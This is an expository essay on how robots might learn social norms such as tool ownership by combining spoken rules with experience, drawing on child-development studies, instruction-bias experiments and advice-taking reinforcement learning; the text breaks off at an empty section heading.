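# Teaching Robots Social Norms by Combining Verbal Instruction with Experience

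## Two ways to learn a norm: being told and finding out

Robots that share rooms with people need to follow social norms, the standards by which a group permits, forbids or requires certain acts. People learn these norms in two ways. Sometimes another person tells them the rule. More often they work it out from cases, by acting and seeing what happens, being corrected, and watching others. Roboticists would like robots to learn in both ways, and to use what they learn in one way when learning in the other.

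Suppose Ana owns a shared workshop where a robot fetches and tidies, and she tells it, "Don't take my tools." A new human colleague would need no further explanation, but the robot still has to work out several things Ana did not mention. One is which tools are hers. The chisels on her bench presumably are, but perhaps not the drill she bought for everyone, and it is unclear whether the saw she borrowed from a friend counts. The robot also has to work out whether the rule holds at night, when it tidies and nobody is working, and whether "taking" includes carrying a chisel out of the building, passing it to someone who asks, or lifting it for a moment to sweep underneath.

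Ana has not been careless. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argue that any instruction leaves both the context and the act underspecified. On their account, a robot given the rule "if C, then A" must still recognise when C holds and choose the right form of A. Norms vary greatly with context. When the researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene.

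The robot could find out by trying instead of being told. Suppose it lifts a chisel and Ana protests. Her protest makes clear that she objects to that act, but not what else she would object to. She may object to robots handling chisels, anything sharp, or anything of hers, or to being interrupted while she is working.

In a 2018 interview, the Yale roboticist Brian Scassellati said that combining the two kinds of learning may be easy for people but is much harder for robots. He was describing the project reported in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018), in which a robot learned who owned which objects and what it was allowed to do with them. The interview is the only source for the remark, which is his judgement after just helping to build such a system, not a measured comparison of people and robots.

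### What makes something a norm

A social norm is a standard shared by a group about which acts are permitted, forbidden or required, and members usually disapprove when someone violates it. Malle and his co-authors give two conditions for a norm. Enough people in the community must follow the directive, and enough of them must demand that the others follow it too. Taking milk in coffee is only a common preference, because many people do it but none of them minds if someone else drinks it black. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people both do it and demand it of others.

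The word "usually" in the definition hides a disagreement about whether norms require sanctions, which are observable responses that mark an act as a violation, such as a reprimand. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition because a community might maintain a norm without ever needing one. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. They count even smiles and gossip as sanctions, which narrows the disagreement. The remaining difference affects how a robot should interpret the absence of sanctions. If norms are patterns of sanctioning, a long period without any sanctions suggests that no norm exists, but if norms can exist without sanctions, a robot that waits for disapproval could miss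 the norms that everybody follows.

Both views agree that a norm is more than a regularity in what people do. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, a collective habit that people would keep up whatever they expected of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines an empirical expectation as a belief that others will behave in some way, and a normative expectation as a belief that others think one ought to. On Bicchieri's account, people conform to a social norm on condition that they hold both. A norm can also exist when few people visibly follow it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that they would not have to share a kill. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few, yet the sharing norm explains why the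 men hunted alone.

Still, people do infer what they should do from what is common. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) described behaviours as common or uncommon to 2,671 participants across six studies. Participants revised their beliefs about what people should do as well as what they do. A robot that treats frequency as some evidence of a norm is therefore doing what people do, but it goes wrong when it treats frequency as proof.

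Physical limits and personal preferences can also look like norms to an observer. If the robot never touches the top shelf because its arm is too short, it is not following a norm, since a norm presupposes that one could act otherwise (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2024, *Normativity*). Norms apply to any relevant agent in equivalent circumstances, so if Ana just likes her screwdrivers stored with the handles to the left, that is a preference.

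"Don't take my tools" seems to be partly a norm and partly a preference. The wish is Ana's own, and she could drop it tomorrow, but it binds other people because the workshop shares a standard that owners decide who uses their things. A robot that treats her sentence only as a personal preference will leave her tools alone but take the next person's pliers. If it instead treats everything she says as a workshop rule, it will apply her preferences to everyone, for example by turning all their screwdrivers to the left.

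### Where the evidence comes from

An instruction, meaning an utterance that states a general rule, is the most direct evidence a learner can get. It can also convey how strongly people care, since "we'd rather you didn't" and "it is forbidden" differ in force. But instructions are scarce. Malle and his co-authors note that communities post few of their rules on signs and may put even fewer into speech. Children pick up much of what they need without deliberate teaching, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). People cannot put some norms into words. Leibo and colleagues give the example of conversational distance, where people in one culture largely agree on when a stranger is standing too close but cannot state the rule they are applying.

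Everything else a learner can use comes from single cases and is called experience. The simplest kind is an object-specific permission, a statement that one act on one object is allowed or forbidden, such as "don't throw this wallet away." Evaluative feedback is a rating of what the robot has just done, such as "good", "bad" or a number. It takes the teacher almost no effort, but it includes no reasons. If Ana says "bad" after the robot has crossed the room, picked up a chisel and bumped the bench, the robot can't tell which of the three she disliked.

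A person can demonstrate a wanted behaviour by performing it or by guiding the robot's arm through it. Learning methods generally assume that demonstrators behave as well as possible by their own standards, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) states explicitly. In a correction, the person improves the robot's flawed attempt, for instance by pushing the arm to where it should have gone. Demonstrations and corrections work better for teaching skills than for teaching prohibitions. Ana often picks up her own chisels, so a robot that copied her would conclude that picking up Ana's chisels is fine. Malle and his co-authors describe the same problem in a classroom, where a machine that learned from everyone's behaviour without distinguishing their roles would infer that the teacher keeps breaking the rules for students.

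The behavior of bystanders is the most plentiful evidence, but it reveals little about prohibitions, because people who respect one do nothing a robot could observe. Nobody touches Ana's chisels, but nobody touches the fire extinguisher or the broken radio either. Bicchieri makes the same point about living abroad, where newcomers learn unwritten rules, such as not staring at passers-by, slowly and through misunderstandings and mistakes. Considering the advantages and disadvantages of an act helps a little. Everyone at an ice-cream stand would rather order at once, so the fact that they wait in line suggests a norm, while the fact that they eat the ice cream afterwards does not. To use this clue, a robot has to work out what people would have preferred to do instead.

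Sanctions on other people provide some of the missing evidence. If Ana snaps at a visitor who pockets her tape measure, the robot learns about a prohibition without breaking it. Leibo and his co-authors regard this effect on the audience as a main function of sanctions. When someone complains to a friend about the prime minister, the complaint doesn't punish the prime minister, who isn't listening, but the friend learns what people expect of someone in that role. This kind of evidence is scarce in groups where almost everyone complies, because people rarely have a reason to scold anyone. Praise doesn't make up for the shortage, since people don't praise each other for ordinary compliance such as standing in line.

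### A rule or a case

Instruction differs from experience in that the teacher has already done the generalising, whether or not the evidence is spoken. "Don't take that one" is speech, but it counts as experience because it settles only one act on one object, and the robot has to generalise from it as it would from a frown or a hand laid on the chisel. A printed notice that reads "Members' tools: ask first" is an instruction because it gives the general rule. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction in its classification of the ways people teach machines. Demonstrations, ratings and corrections concern particular instances, while descriptive feedback concerns features, the measurable properties that many situations share.

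A robot given a general rule must decide which objects and moments it covers, while a robot given a case must infer a rule that the teacher never stated. Real utterances often require both at once. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a robot reaches for a mug and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has forbidden one act on one mug, named its owner, and hinted at a rule about other people's property.

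### How a robot represents what it learns

Most methods for robots use the terms state, action and policy. A state is the robot's representation of its situation, built from camera images and other sensor readings. It might include where the chisel lies and who is standing nearby. An action is something the robot can do in that state. Engineers choose how finely to divide actions, from turning a single joint to putting the chisel on the shelf. A policy is a mapping from states to actions, in effect the robot's habits.

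A reward function gives each situation or act a number, which the robot tries to maximise. In reinforcement learning the robot improves its policy by acting, receiving rewards and shifting towards the actions that earned more. The quantity it aims for, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it, is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 8.1 today.

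Reinforcement learning is awkward for teaching norms in two ways. First, the learner must explore, which means sometimes trying actions that look worse because they may turn out better. A robot exploring the norms of a workshop would take people's things to see who objects, and Malle and his co-authors reject that way of learning for machines that live among people. Second, the learner needs a reward function, but nobody can write down a number for every act that Ana might mind. Metz and colleagues observe that defining a valid reward function is often as hard as solving the whole problem. Robots therefore often learn an estimate of it from what people say and do.

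Many of the methods use probability to handle doubt about their estimates. A prior is the probability that a learner gives to a hypothesis before it considers a new piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a cleaning robot gives a mug an even chance of belonging to somebody, and people object nine times in ten when it removes an owned mug and once in ten when it removes an unowned one. After a single objection, the posterior that the mug has an owner is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9.

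### What it takes to combine them

A robot can learn from both instruction and experience without combining them. An engineer could give it a list of spoken rules and a separate policy trained on ratings, and have the list overrule the policy whenever they conflict. Such a robot would always obey Ana's words as it first understood them. If she later handed it one of her chisels and asked it to take the chisel to a colleague, it would either refuse or store a single exception, without revising its idea of what she had meant by "take".

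To combine instruction with experience, the robot must let each change how it interprets the other. An instruction can help the robot interpret events. Suppose Ana lifts a hammer out of the robot's gripper without a word. She might just need a hammer, but if the robot has heard "don't take my tools", her action looks much more like a sanction, and it also suggests that the hammer is hers. Events can also clarify the instruction. If the robot moves her chisels while sweeping, day after day, and she watches and does not mind, "take" probably did not include that. Her calm would have told the robot very little if it had never heard the rule.

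Malle and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of hybrid. Designers would give a robot a starting set of norms for its role, and the robot would then revise them through instruction, observation and people's disapproval, asking for advice when it needs to. They describe what such a robot should be able to do, but they give no procedure for deciding whether the robot has misunderstood the rule or misread the event when Ana's words and conduct seem to disagree.

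## How people combine instruction and experience, and when they fail to

If Ana gives her rule to a new human colleague, he will probably get through his first week without taking anything he shouldn't, because he already dislikes upsetting people, knows what owning something involves, and can usually guess why a speaker mentioned one thing and left out another. Nichols (2026) argues in *Moral Learning* that learning in general needs both input and a mind able to use it. Much of the apparent ease with which people combine instruction and experience comes from the concerns, knowledge and skills they bring to both.

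### What people bring to a rule

Some reactions to others' distress appear very early. Nichols describes a 1971 experiment in which newborns cried more at a recording of another newborn's cry than at a computer-made cry or at white noise of the same loudness. Six-month-olds who saw another baby fussing mostly responded by leaning towards it, gesturing or touching it. Other mammals react to distress too: most of the rhesus monkeys in a 1964 study went hungry rather than pull a chain that brought them food but gave another monkey an electric shock. A learner with such reactions gets feedback from other people's distress without being told that it counts against what he did.

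No one could learn a whole set of norms from distress alone, though, because norms vary in ways that distress does not. Nichols notes that the Mbuti think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to steal from outsiders, who presumably mind just as much. In parts of south India, a person may marry the child of a mother's brother but not the child of a mother's sister. It is hard to see how a child could discover this rule by trial and error. Nichols therefore considers the ability to learn from testimony, meaning what other people say, a critical part of moral learning.

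Ownership also depends on things no one can see. In *Young Children Enforce Social Norms*, Schmidt and Tomasello distinguish norms that regulate things people would do anyway from constitutive norms, which create new social facts in the form "X counts as Y in context C". They give the example of marriage. People would have children without it, but the institution creates roles that carry powers. Property seems to work the same way. A chisel counts as Ana's because of how she got it, and this gives her the power to lend it, refuse it or give it away. Her colleague knows this before she says anything, so he only has to learn which things are hers and what she minds.

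### Reading a norm into a single act

Children start treating norms as binding on everyone at about age three. In a series of studies by Hannes Rakoczy and others, adults taught three-year-olds the rules of a game, and then a puppet played it differently. The children corrected the puppet, often in general terms such as "That's not how it's done!", even though they had never agreed on the rule with the puppet and its mistake did them no harm.

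In those studies, the adults had usually told the children that there was a right way to play. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, dropped the normative wording, and children still thought there were right and wrong ways to do new actions. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, then removed nearly every other hint. They ran two experiments in German daycare centres, each with 48 children aged 36 to 40 months.

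In each trial, an adult rummaged in a bag, pulled out an object and something to use as a tool, and did something pointless with them, such as pushing the object along with a flat piece of wood. For a third of the children, the adult made eye contact and said "Look!" before acting. Another third saw a stranger at a nearby table do the same thing on purpose without addressing them. The rest saw the stranger do it by accident, with an "Oops!" A sleeping puppet then woke up and moved the object in a different way, and the researchers recorded whether the child protested.

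Each child had four trials, so the protest score ran from 0 to 4. Children who watched the demonstration averaged 1.56, those who watched the stranger act deliberately averaged 1.13, and those who saw the accident averaged 0.38. In the second experiment the objects were rubbish, such as a damaged snail shell or a crumpled sandwich paper, which the adult took out of a bin bag with obvious surprise. The averages were lower, at 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19, but followed the same pattern. The demonstration did not produce reliably more protest than the stranger's deliberate act in either experiment.

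The accident condition matters because the children had practised correcting the puppet during a warm-up, and the researchers excluded the few who never did. If the warm-up had merely taught children to correct a clumsy puppet, they would have protested just as often after the accident. Still, even after a direct demonstration with rubbish, the average child protested in less than a quarter of trials. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy, and note that studies with explicit normative language have sometimes found similar rates. They also counted any attempt to show the puppet the adult's way or report the puppet to the adult as protest, so not every protest included normative language such as "should".

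The children in these experiments invented a norm about pushing snail shells, which is why Schmidt and colleagues call them "promiscuous normativists". This habit probably serves children well most of the time. When an adult deliberately does something odd with no visible purpose, such as touching glasses before drinking, there is often a convention behind it, and it might be years before anyone tells the child the rule. But the habit also leads children to infer norms that don't exist. A three-year-old who saw Ana hang one saw by its blade might well object when someone else hung it by the handle.

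Children are quick to infer a norm from very little evidence, but they can limit it to the activity it belongs to. Paulus and Schmidt report in *The early development of the normative mind* that by age three, children apply the rules of games in context-specific ways.

### How a few examples can settle the scope of a rule

A learner who has decided that there is a rule must still decide how much it covers. Suppose Ana has twelve tools in the workshop, four of which are chisels. Three times, she points at a chisel and tells her colleague to leave it alone. He considers two rules that fit everything she has said, a narrow one that covers the four chisels and a wide one that covers all twelve tools.

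The size principle is a way of choosing between them. If Ana picks her examples at random from the things her rule covers, any particular chisel has a 1 in 4 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 12 chance under the wide one. For a rule that covers k objects, the probability of n such examples is

(1/k)ⁿ

provided that all the examples fall under the rule, and zero otherwise. Three examples therefore have a probability of 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/1,728 under the wide one, which favours the narrow rule by 27 to 1. If Ana never points at the same chisel twice, the ratio rises to 55 to 1. Put less formally, it would be a strange coincidence for her to mention only chisels if she minded about everything.

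The colleague's prior beliefs also matter. He might start out thinking the wide rule is nine times as likely as the narrow one, because people who are particular about their chisels are usually particular about their saws. The wide rule would then still lead by 3 to 1 after one example, but the narrow rule would lead by 3 to 1 after three. A single warning about a saw would then eliminate the narrow rule.

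Nichols discusses the size principle among recent attempts to explain moral thinking by statistical learning. The principle is one possible explanation of how a Mbuti child learns a norm against theft that applies only within the group. Suppose the people around her condemn many thefts, and every victim is Mbuti. That pattern would be unlikely if the rule forbade stealing from anyone, so she could infer without being told that it doesn't protect outsiders. But the inference works only if there were thefts from outsiders to condemn. If no outsider ever came near, the lack of such cases would not be evidence that the rule excludes them.

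How the examples were selected matters just as much in the workshop. Suppose the colleague picks up tools at random and happens to get a chisel three times, and Ana objects each time. She would have objected under either rule, so the three objections do not favour the narrow one. If Ana had chosen the chisels as examples herself, the same objections would have been strong evidence for the narrow rule. A learner who combines instruction with experience has to keep track of who chose each example, and people seem to do this from a very young age.

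### What a teacher leaves out

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, study what a learner should conclude from the things a teacher does not show. Their model has two parts that depend on each other. The learner updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that a helpful and knowledgeable teacher chose the evidence. The teacher chooses whatever evidence will raise the learner's confidence in the truth. Writing h for a hypothesis and d for the evidence, the two parts are

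P(learner believes h after seeing d) ∝ P(teacher shows d if h is true) × P(h)

P(teacher shows d if h is true) ∝ P(learner believes h after seeing d)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". One can solve the pair by starting with a naive learner and going back and forth.

An adult demonstrates only the squeak of a toy that certainly squeaks and has a 50% chance of also lighting up. A naive learner still puts the chance of a light at 50%, because the toy would squeak either way. But a teacher who knew about a light could have removed all doubt by showing both functions, so showing only the squeak is evidence that there is no light. In the first round of the calculation, a teacher whose toy has a light shows only the squeak one time in three, while a teacher whose toy only squeaks always does. This raises the learner's confidence that there is no light to 75%. A second round raises it to 83%,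 and a third to 88%.

The inference fails if the adult doesn't know the toy, or if something interrupts her. Bonawitz and colleagues tested whether children respect these limits. They built a plastic-pipe toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed mirror image, and gave it to 85 preschoolers, aged four to six, at a science museum. One group saw an adult say "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and make it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult then said she had to go and write something down. In the third group, the adult said she had "just found" the toy and made it squeak, apparently by accident. The fourth group saw no demonstration. The adult then invited every child to find out how the toy worked, and left.

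A second experiment, with 64 children, examined overheard teaching. The adult either taught the child, another child two metres away, or the child's own parent, or made the toy squeak for her own amusement.

| What the child saw | Different actions tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Adult teaches the squeak | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Adult teaches it, then breaks off | 5.30 | 1.30 |
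| Adult finds it by accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Adult teaches the child | 3.13 | 0.50 |
| Adult teaches another child | 3.94 | 0.75 |
| Adult teaches the child's parent | 5.31 | 1.31 |
| Adult squeaks it for herself | 5.13 | 1.00 |

Children given a full lesson tried fewer things and found fewer functions than children given no lesson. They also spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident. All three groups had seen the same tube make the same noise, but they drew different conclusions because they considered what the adult knew and whether she had finished.

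The overheard lessons also fit the model. A teacher chooses what to show according to what the pupil already believes, so a lesson for another child should be nearly as informative to a preschooler as a lesson for herself, while a lesson for an adult might leave out a lot. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the children may instead have found an unfamiliar child more interesting to watch than a parent, but they note that the children learned the squeak equally well in both cases.

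Older learners also trust some sources more than others. *Experiential reward learning outweighs instruction prior to adulthood* (Decker, Lourenco and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that advice has more influence when the adviser seems expert. A rule's past success can matter too. In *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, Ruiz Méndez (2024) gave eight undergraduates two rules that earned rewards at different rates, then put the rules in conflict. The students favoured the rule that had earned rewards at the higher rate. The sample is small, so this result is preliminary, but it shows that experience can affect which instruction people follow.

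For norms, the preschoolers' inference is about as risky as it is useful. If Ana shows a colleague round the workshop and tells him not to touch the chisels or the saws, he will assume that the drill is fine because she would otherwise have mentioned it. He is probably right, unless she was interrupted or forgot the drill was there. But after a confident tour, he will be less inclined to check. Bonawitz and colleagues found no general answer to whether teaching is worth this drawback, since it depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely the learner is to discover the rest alone. They suggest that letting learners explore before the lesson might preserve some of the benefits of both teaching and exploration.

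### When the advice is false

The children with the pipe toy never saw evidence against what the adult had told them. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) set instruction directly against experience. Their participants chose between symbols with different probabilities of reward, after the researchers had falsely told them that a particular symbol was the best or the worst. The participants kept following the instruction even though the results repeatedly contradicted it.

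Decker and colleagues turned the task into a game for players of different ages, who helped a mouse find cheese by choosing between two coloured holes. There were three pairs of holes. In one pair, the better hole had cheese 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the other two pairs, the chances were 70% and 30%. Before starting, players read an on-screen hint that one hole had a good chance of containing cheese, but it was actually a 30% hole. They then saw each pair 60 times and learned after every choice whether they had found the cheese.

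In the test that followed, players chose between all possible pairs of holes without feedback. One pair included the recommended hole and another 30% hole that no hint had mentioned. Someone who had learned only from the cheese should pick each about half the time. The 26 adults picked the recommended hole 81% of the time. The 30 children, aged 6 to 12, picked it 61% of the time, and the 31 adolescents 54%, which is close to chance. The adults did better than the younger groups on the holes that the hint had not mentioned, so they were not worse learners in general.

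Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in the adults. Doll and colleagues compared two accounts of how the prefrontal cortex, which holds rules and instructions, affects the striatum, a region deep in the brain that learns the value of actions from reward. In one account, the striatum learns the true odds, but the instruction overrides it when the person chooses. In the other, the instruction distorts the learning itself, so the striatum learns a false value. Their data fitted the distortion account better. They describe the distortion as a confirmation bias, in which results count for more when they agree with the instruction and less when they disagree.

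Decker and colleagues give this account a simple form. Let Q be the learner's estimate of how often the recommended hole pays, α the learning rate, and b the strength of the bias. Then

after finding cheese: new Q = Q + bα(1 − Q)

after finding none: new Q = Q − (α/b)Q

When b is 1, there is no bias, and Q settles around the true rate. The median estimate for adults was 3.31, which means a success carried about eleven times the weight of a failure. With that figure, the equations predict that the estimate for a hole with a 30% success rate would drift towards 82% and stay there. More practice would not help, because each new result would be distorted in the same way. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, a study of how misleading cues affect judgments of pain and effort, similarly warns that confirmation bias can stop expectations from ever converging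 on the truth, or even make the cues' influence grow.

Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour but explained it differently. They told adults that a symbol that was rewarded 30% of the time had "the best chance of being correct". Among the 103 whose data they kept, the odds of choosing that symbol over an equally poor one were nearly five to one, even after 240 training trials. They then compared the distortion model with one in which people learn each symbol's chance of reward correctly but add a fixed bonus to the recommended symbol when choosing. The bonus model fitted better than the distortion model in both training and the final test, though in training it did not clearly beat a third model in which people drop the advice only once they are confident it is wrong.

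This seriously challenges the distortion account, since Decker and colleagues had compared that account only with a model that had no bias, but it doesn't settle the matter. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* interprets the earlier behavioural and brain evidence as favouring an effect on how people process outcomes, before any decision. The difference matters in practice. If people have learned the truth but are overriding it, telling them to forget the advice should correct their choices at once. If the advice has distorted what they learned, they will need new experience and will need to interpret it with less bias than before.

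Verbal instruction can change some of what people have learned from experience. A brain-imaging study, *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, found that instructions changed learned responses to unpleasant events in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex but not in the amygdala, which is closely involved in learning about threats. A correction may therefore change some of a person's responses but not others.

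Children resisted the false hint in the mouse game well, although slightly younger children let a lesson narrow their play with the pipe toy. The two experiments differed in how children got evidence. The mouse game kept presenting both holes and giving results, so players received evidence against the hint whether or not they looked for it. Children with the pipe toy had to look for evidence themselves, and the lesson had given them a reason not to. The hint also appeared as text on a screen, with no speaker, and Decker and colleagues note that advice from a parent, teacher or friend might have had a different effect. Their results do not show that children would discount a norm that Ana had told them in person.

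### Rules that outlast their reasons

*The rule-based insensitivity effect*, a systematic review, takes its title from behavioural psychologists' name for cases where people keep following a rule and stop responding to other consequences, sometimes after the rule is no longer accurate. This tendency can also be valuable. *Follow, Flex, and Flout* explains that people usually learn behaviour faster from rules than from consequences, and that rules work better when consequences are remote or complicated. For example, each cigarette brings a smoker an immediate reward while quitting brings little, so a person who responded only to immediate consequences would keep smoking.

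Prohibitions are especially likely to be followed after the reasons for them are gone, because people who obey them miss the evidence that things have changed. In the mouse game, a player who followed the hint at least found out how often the hole was empty. If Ana's colleague never touches her tools, he won't learn from her reaction that she stopped minding about the hammer last spring. He might notice her lending it to others, but a clear instruction gives him little reason to watch for that. Someone who had never heard the rule might have borrowed the hammer, seen her shrug, and understood better what she wants.

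It is still reasonable to believe what people say. In an article from Brown University (2011), Michael Frank, who worked with Doll on the false-instruction studies, suggests that the bias could be a by-product of a system that evolved to learn efficiently. The article contrasts a high-voltage warning sign, which nobody should test, with a tip that a certain slot machine pays off, which a player should abandon after enough losses. Many workshop norms fall between the two. Finding out by trial whether Ana minds is seldom dangerous, but it uses up some goodwill, and her word is usually reliable.

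Scassellati's remark that people may find it easy to combine instruction and experience is therefore most convincing as a claim about speed. A three-year-old can infer a norm from one odd gesture, and a preschooler can adjust what she infers from a lesson according to whether the teacher finished it. Adults act on an instruction as soon as they hear it. But in the experiments where instruction conflicted with experience, adults gave the instruction more weight than the evidence warranted, with little sign of effort.

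## Why the combination is hard for a robot

Unlike Ana's human colleague, a robot has only what engineers have programmed or trained into it, and for most of the field's history that included very little about owners, tools or workshops. At least six obstacles follow. Some make it hard for the robot to use what Ana says, and others to use what happens afterwards. The last arises when a robot is told a rule after it has learned from practice.

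### There is no obvious place to put a rule

Suppose the workshop robot learned to tidy by practice. Its controller is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that together turn camera images into movements. Thousands of trials have adjusted those numbers to favour movements that leave the floor and benches clear. Then Ana says, "Don't take my tools." No single number stands for Ana, tools or taking, so an engineer trying to add the rule would not know which numbers to change. The robot could store a recording of her sentence and still clear away her chisels, because storing the recording does not change the numbers that control its movements.

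This problem is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) discussed Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which improved by adjusting the weight it gave to factors in a position. He noted that no such scheme could discover an abstract principle of the game, such as the one players call the opposition. A small change that is easy to state in words may not correspond to any simple change in a network, so trial and error is unlikely to find it. He concluded that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

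McCarthy's remedy was the advice taker, a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and act on what it deduced from them. His example was a trip to the airport. The program would be given sixteen premises, including that he was at his desk, that the desk and the car were at home, that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, and that he wanted to be at the airport. It would deduce that he could walk to the car and then drive, and it would start with the walk. Anyone could change its behaviour by adding a sentence. But the advice taker was only a proposal, and McCarthy had not fully worked out how it would pick those sixteen premises from all the sentences it held. He also put off learning from experience until the program could be told things.

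*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent with explicit norms can also cite them to justify what it did, even when two norms conflict. A trained policy contains only choices of action, so it cannot represent a conflict between norms. If the tidying robot had only a trained policy, it could not give Ana a reason for moving her chisel.

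Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, found a way to put rules into a network. Their learner used the network to estimate how much each possible action was worth in the current situation. A person watching could offer advice at any time in a simple programming language. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on an earlier version of the work, gives an example from a video game: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north. The system converted the advice into extra units in the network. These units had adjustable numbers like the rest of the network, so later trials could refine the advice, or cancel its effect if it was bad.

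According to Nandivada, learners without advice earned an average total reward of 1.32 after 3,000 rounds of training, while learners that received one of four pieces of advice after the first 1,000 rounds earned between 1.72 and 2.01. But that version accepted only one piece of advice at a time, and someone had to define each term, such as "near" or "obstacle", for the program that converted the advice.

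Washing out is a more serious problem for norms than for game advice. Advice about a game is a claim about what will score well, so it makes sense for the score to correct it. Ana's rule is not a prediction about reward, but if the robot is rewarded for clear benches, it will treat every chisel it puts away as evidence against her rule and eventually unlearn it.

### Words have to be linked to things

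Even with a place for rules, the robot needs to know what Ana's words refer to. Linking a word to the things, places and acts that a robot can perceive or perform is called grounding. A robot that has linked "chisel" to screwdrivers will apply her instruction about chisels to screwdrivers and take all her chisels.

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted to let people give advice in ordinary English. They used simulated football, with three players trying to keep the ball from two opponents in a 20-metre square. They took 500 coaching instructions in a formal language, wrote an English version of each, and had a program learn rules for translating the English into the formal language. One rule might turn "player 2 has the ball" into a formal condition, another might turn "pass to player 10" into a formal action, and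 a third would join the two. The program translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly, and most of the others mostly correctly. Mostly correct translations are worrying for prohibitions, because missing only the first word of "Don't take my tools" turns it into an order to take them.

For the football trials, the researchers supplied advice in the formal language. The players had learned a value for each action, which estimated how long the team would keep the ball after taking it. When a piece of advice applied, the program added 2.0 to the value of a recommended action or subtracted 2.0 from the value of a discouraged one. Three of the four pieces of advice helped, including one to hold the ball when no opponent was within eight metres. The fourth, against passing along the edges of the field, gave no consistent benefit. It was the only prohibition, and one prohibition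 in five trials is too little to generalise from. Combinations of advice typically did worse than single pieces. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggest that two pieces recommending different actions may have cancelled each other out. In the workshop, "leave my tools alone" and "clear the benches by six" could cancel in the same way, and the robot would then do whatever it did before.

In that system, people still defined by hand what the formal terms meant on the field. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on examples to link instructions to actions. Reward shaping gives a learner extra rewards for progress, so that it does not have to reach the goal by luck before it learns anything. Their agent played *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with ladders, skulls and keys, and earned extra reward when its actions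 matched an instruction.

The researchers cut recordings of people playing into 2,708 three-second clips and paid workers to describe them, which left 6,870 usable descriptions. From these they made 160,000 training pairs, each consisting of a sentence and a list of how often the player had used each of the game's 18 actions. Some pairs were deliberate mismatches. A network learned to estimate whether the sentence and the actions belonged together. If φ is the estimated probability that they do minus the probability that they don't, the extra reward at each step is

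γ × φ(now) − φ(one step ago)

where γ is the usual discount on later rewards. With γ at 0.99, an agent whose actions begin to fit "climb down the ladder" better, so that φ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, earns about 0.39. It loses about 0.40 if φ falls back again.

Across 15 tasks, agents with this extra reward completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 training steps, compared with 903 for agents without it. The extra reward sped up learning on 11 tasks and slowed it on one. The system had trouble with the word "jump", because players usually jumped while moving sideways and people used the same word for every kind of jump. One description of the task where learning slowed was "Jump once then down", but the network's score for that sentence correlated with moving left (0.51) and hardly at all with jumping on the spot (0.07).

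Goyal and colleagues acknowledge two larger gaps. Their method counts actions, which discards their order, a problem that *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later addressed by giving the network whole sequences. The original network also received no information about objects, so it could not use an instruction to avoid the skulls. Given Ana's rule, it might have learned something about "take" but nothing about "my tools".

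The method also has a limit that matters more for norms than for games. The agent loses reward when its actions stop fitting the words, so it gains no reward in the long run from following the words for their own sake. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that was best under the game's own reward is still best after the change. This protects the agent from bad hints, but it also means that instructions can only help it find behaviour that its reward already favours. If the robot's reward favours clearing Ana's bench, no instruction given in this way will make leaving her chisels there the better choice under that reward.

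### How much practice grounding can take

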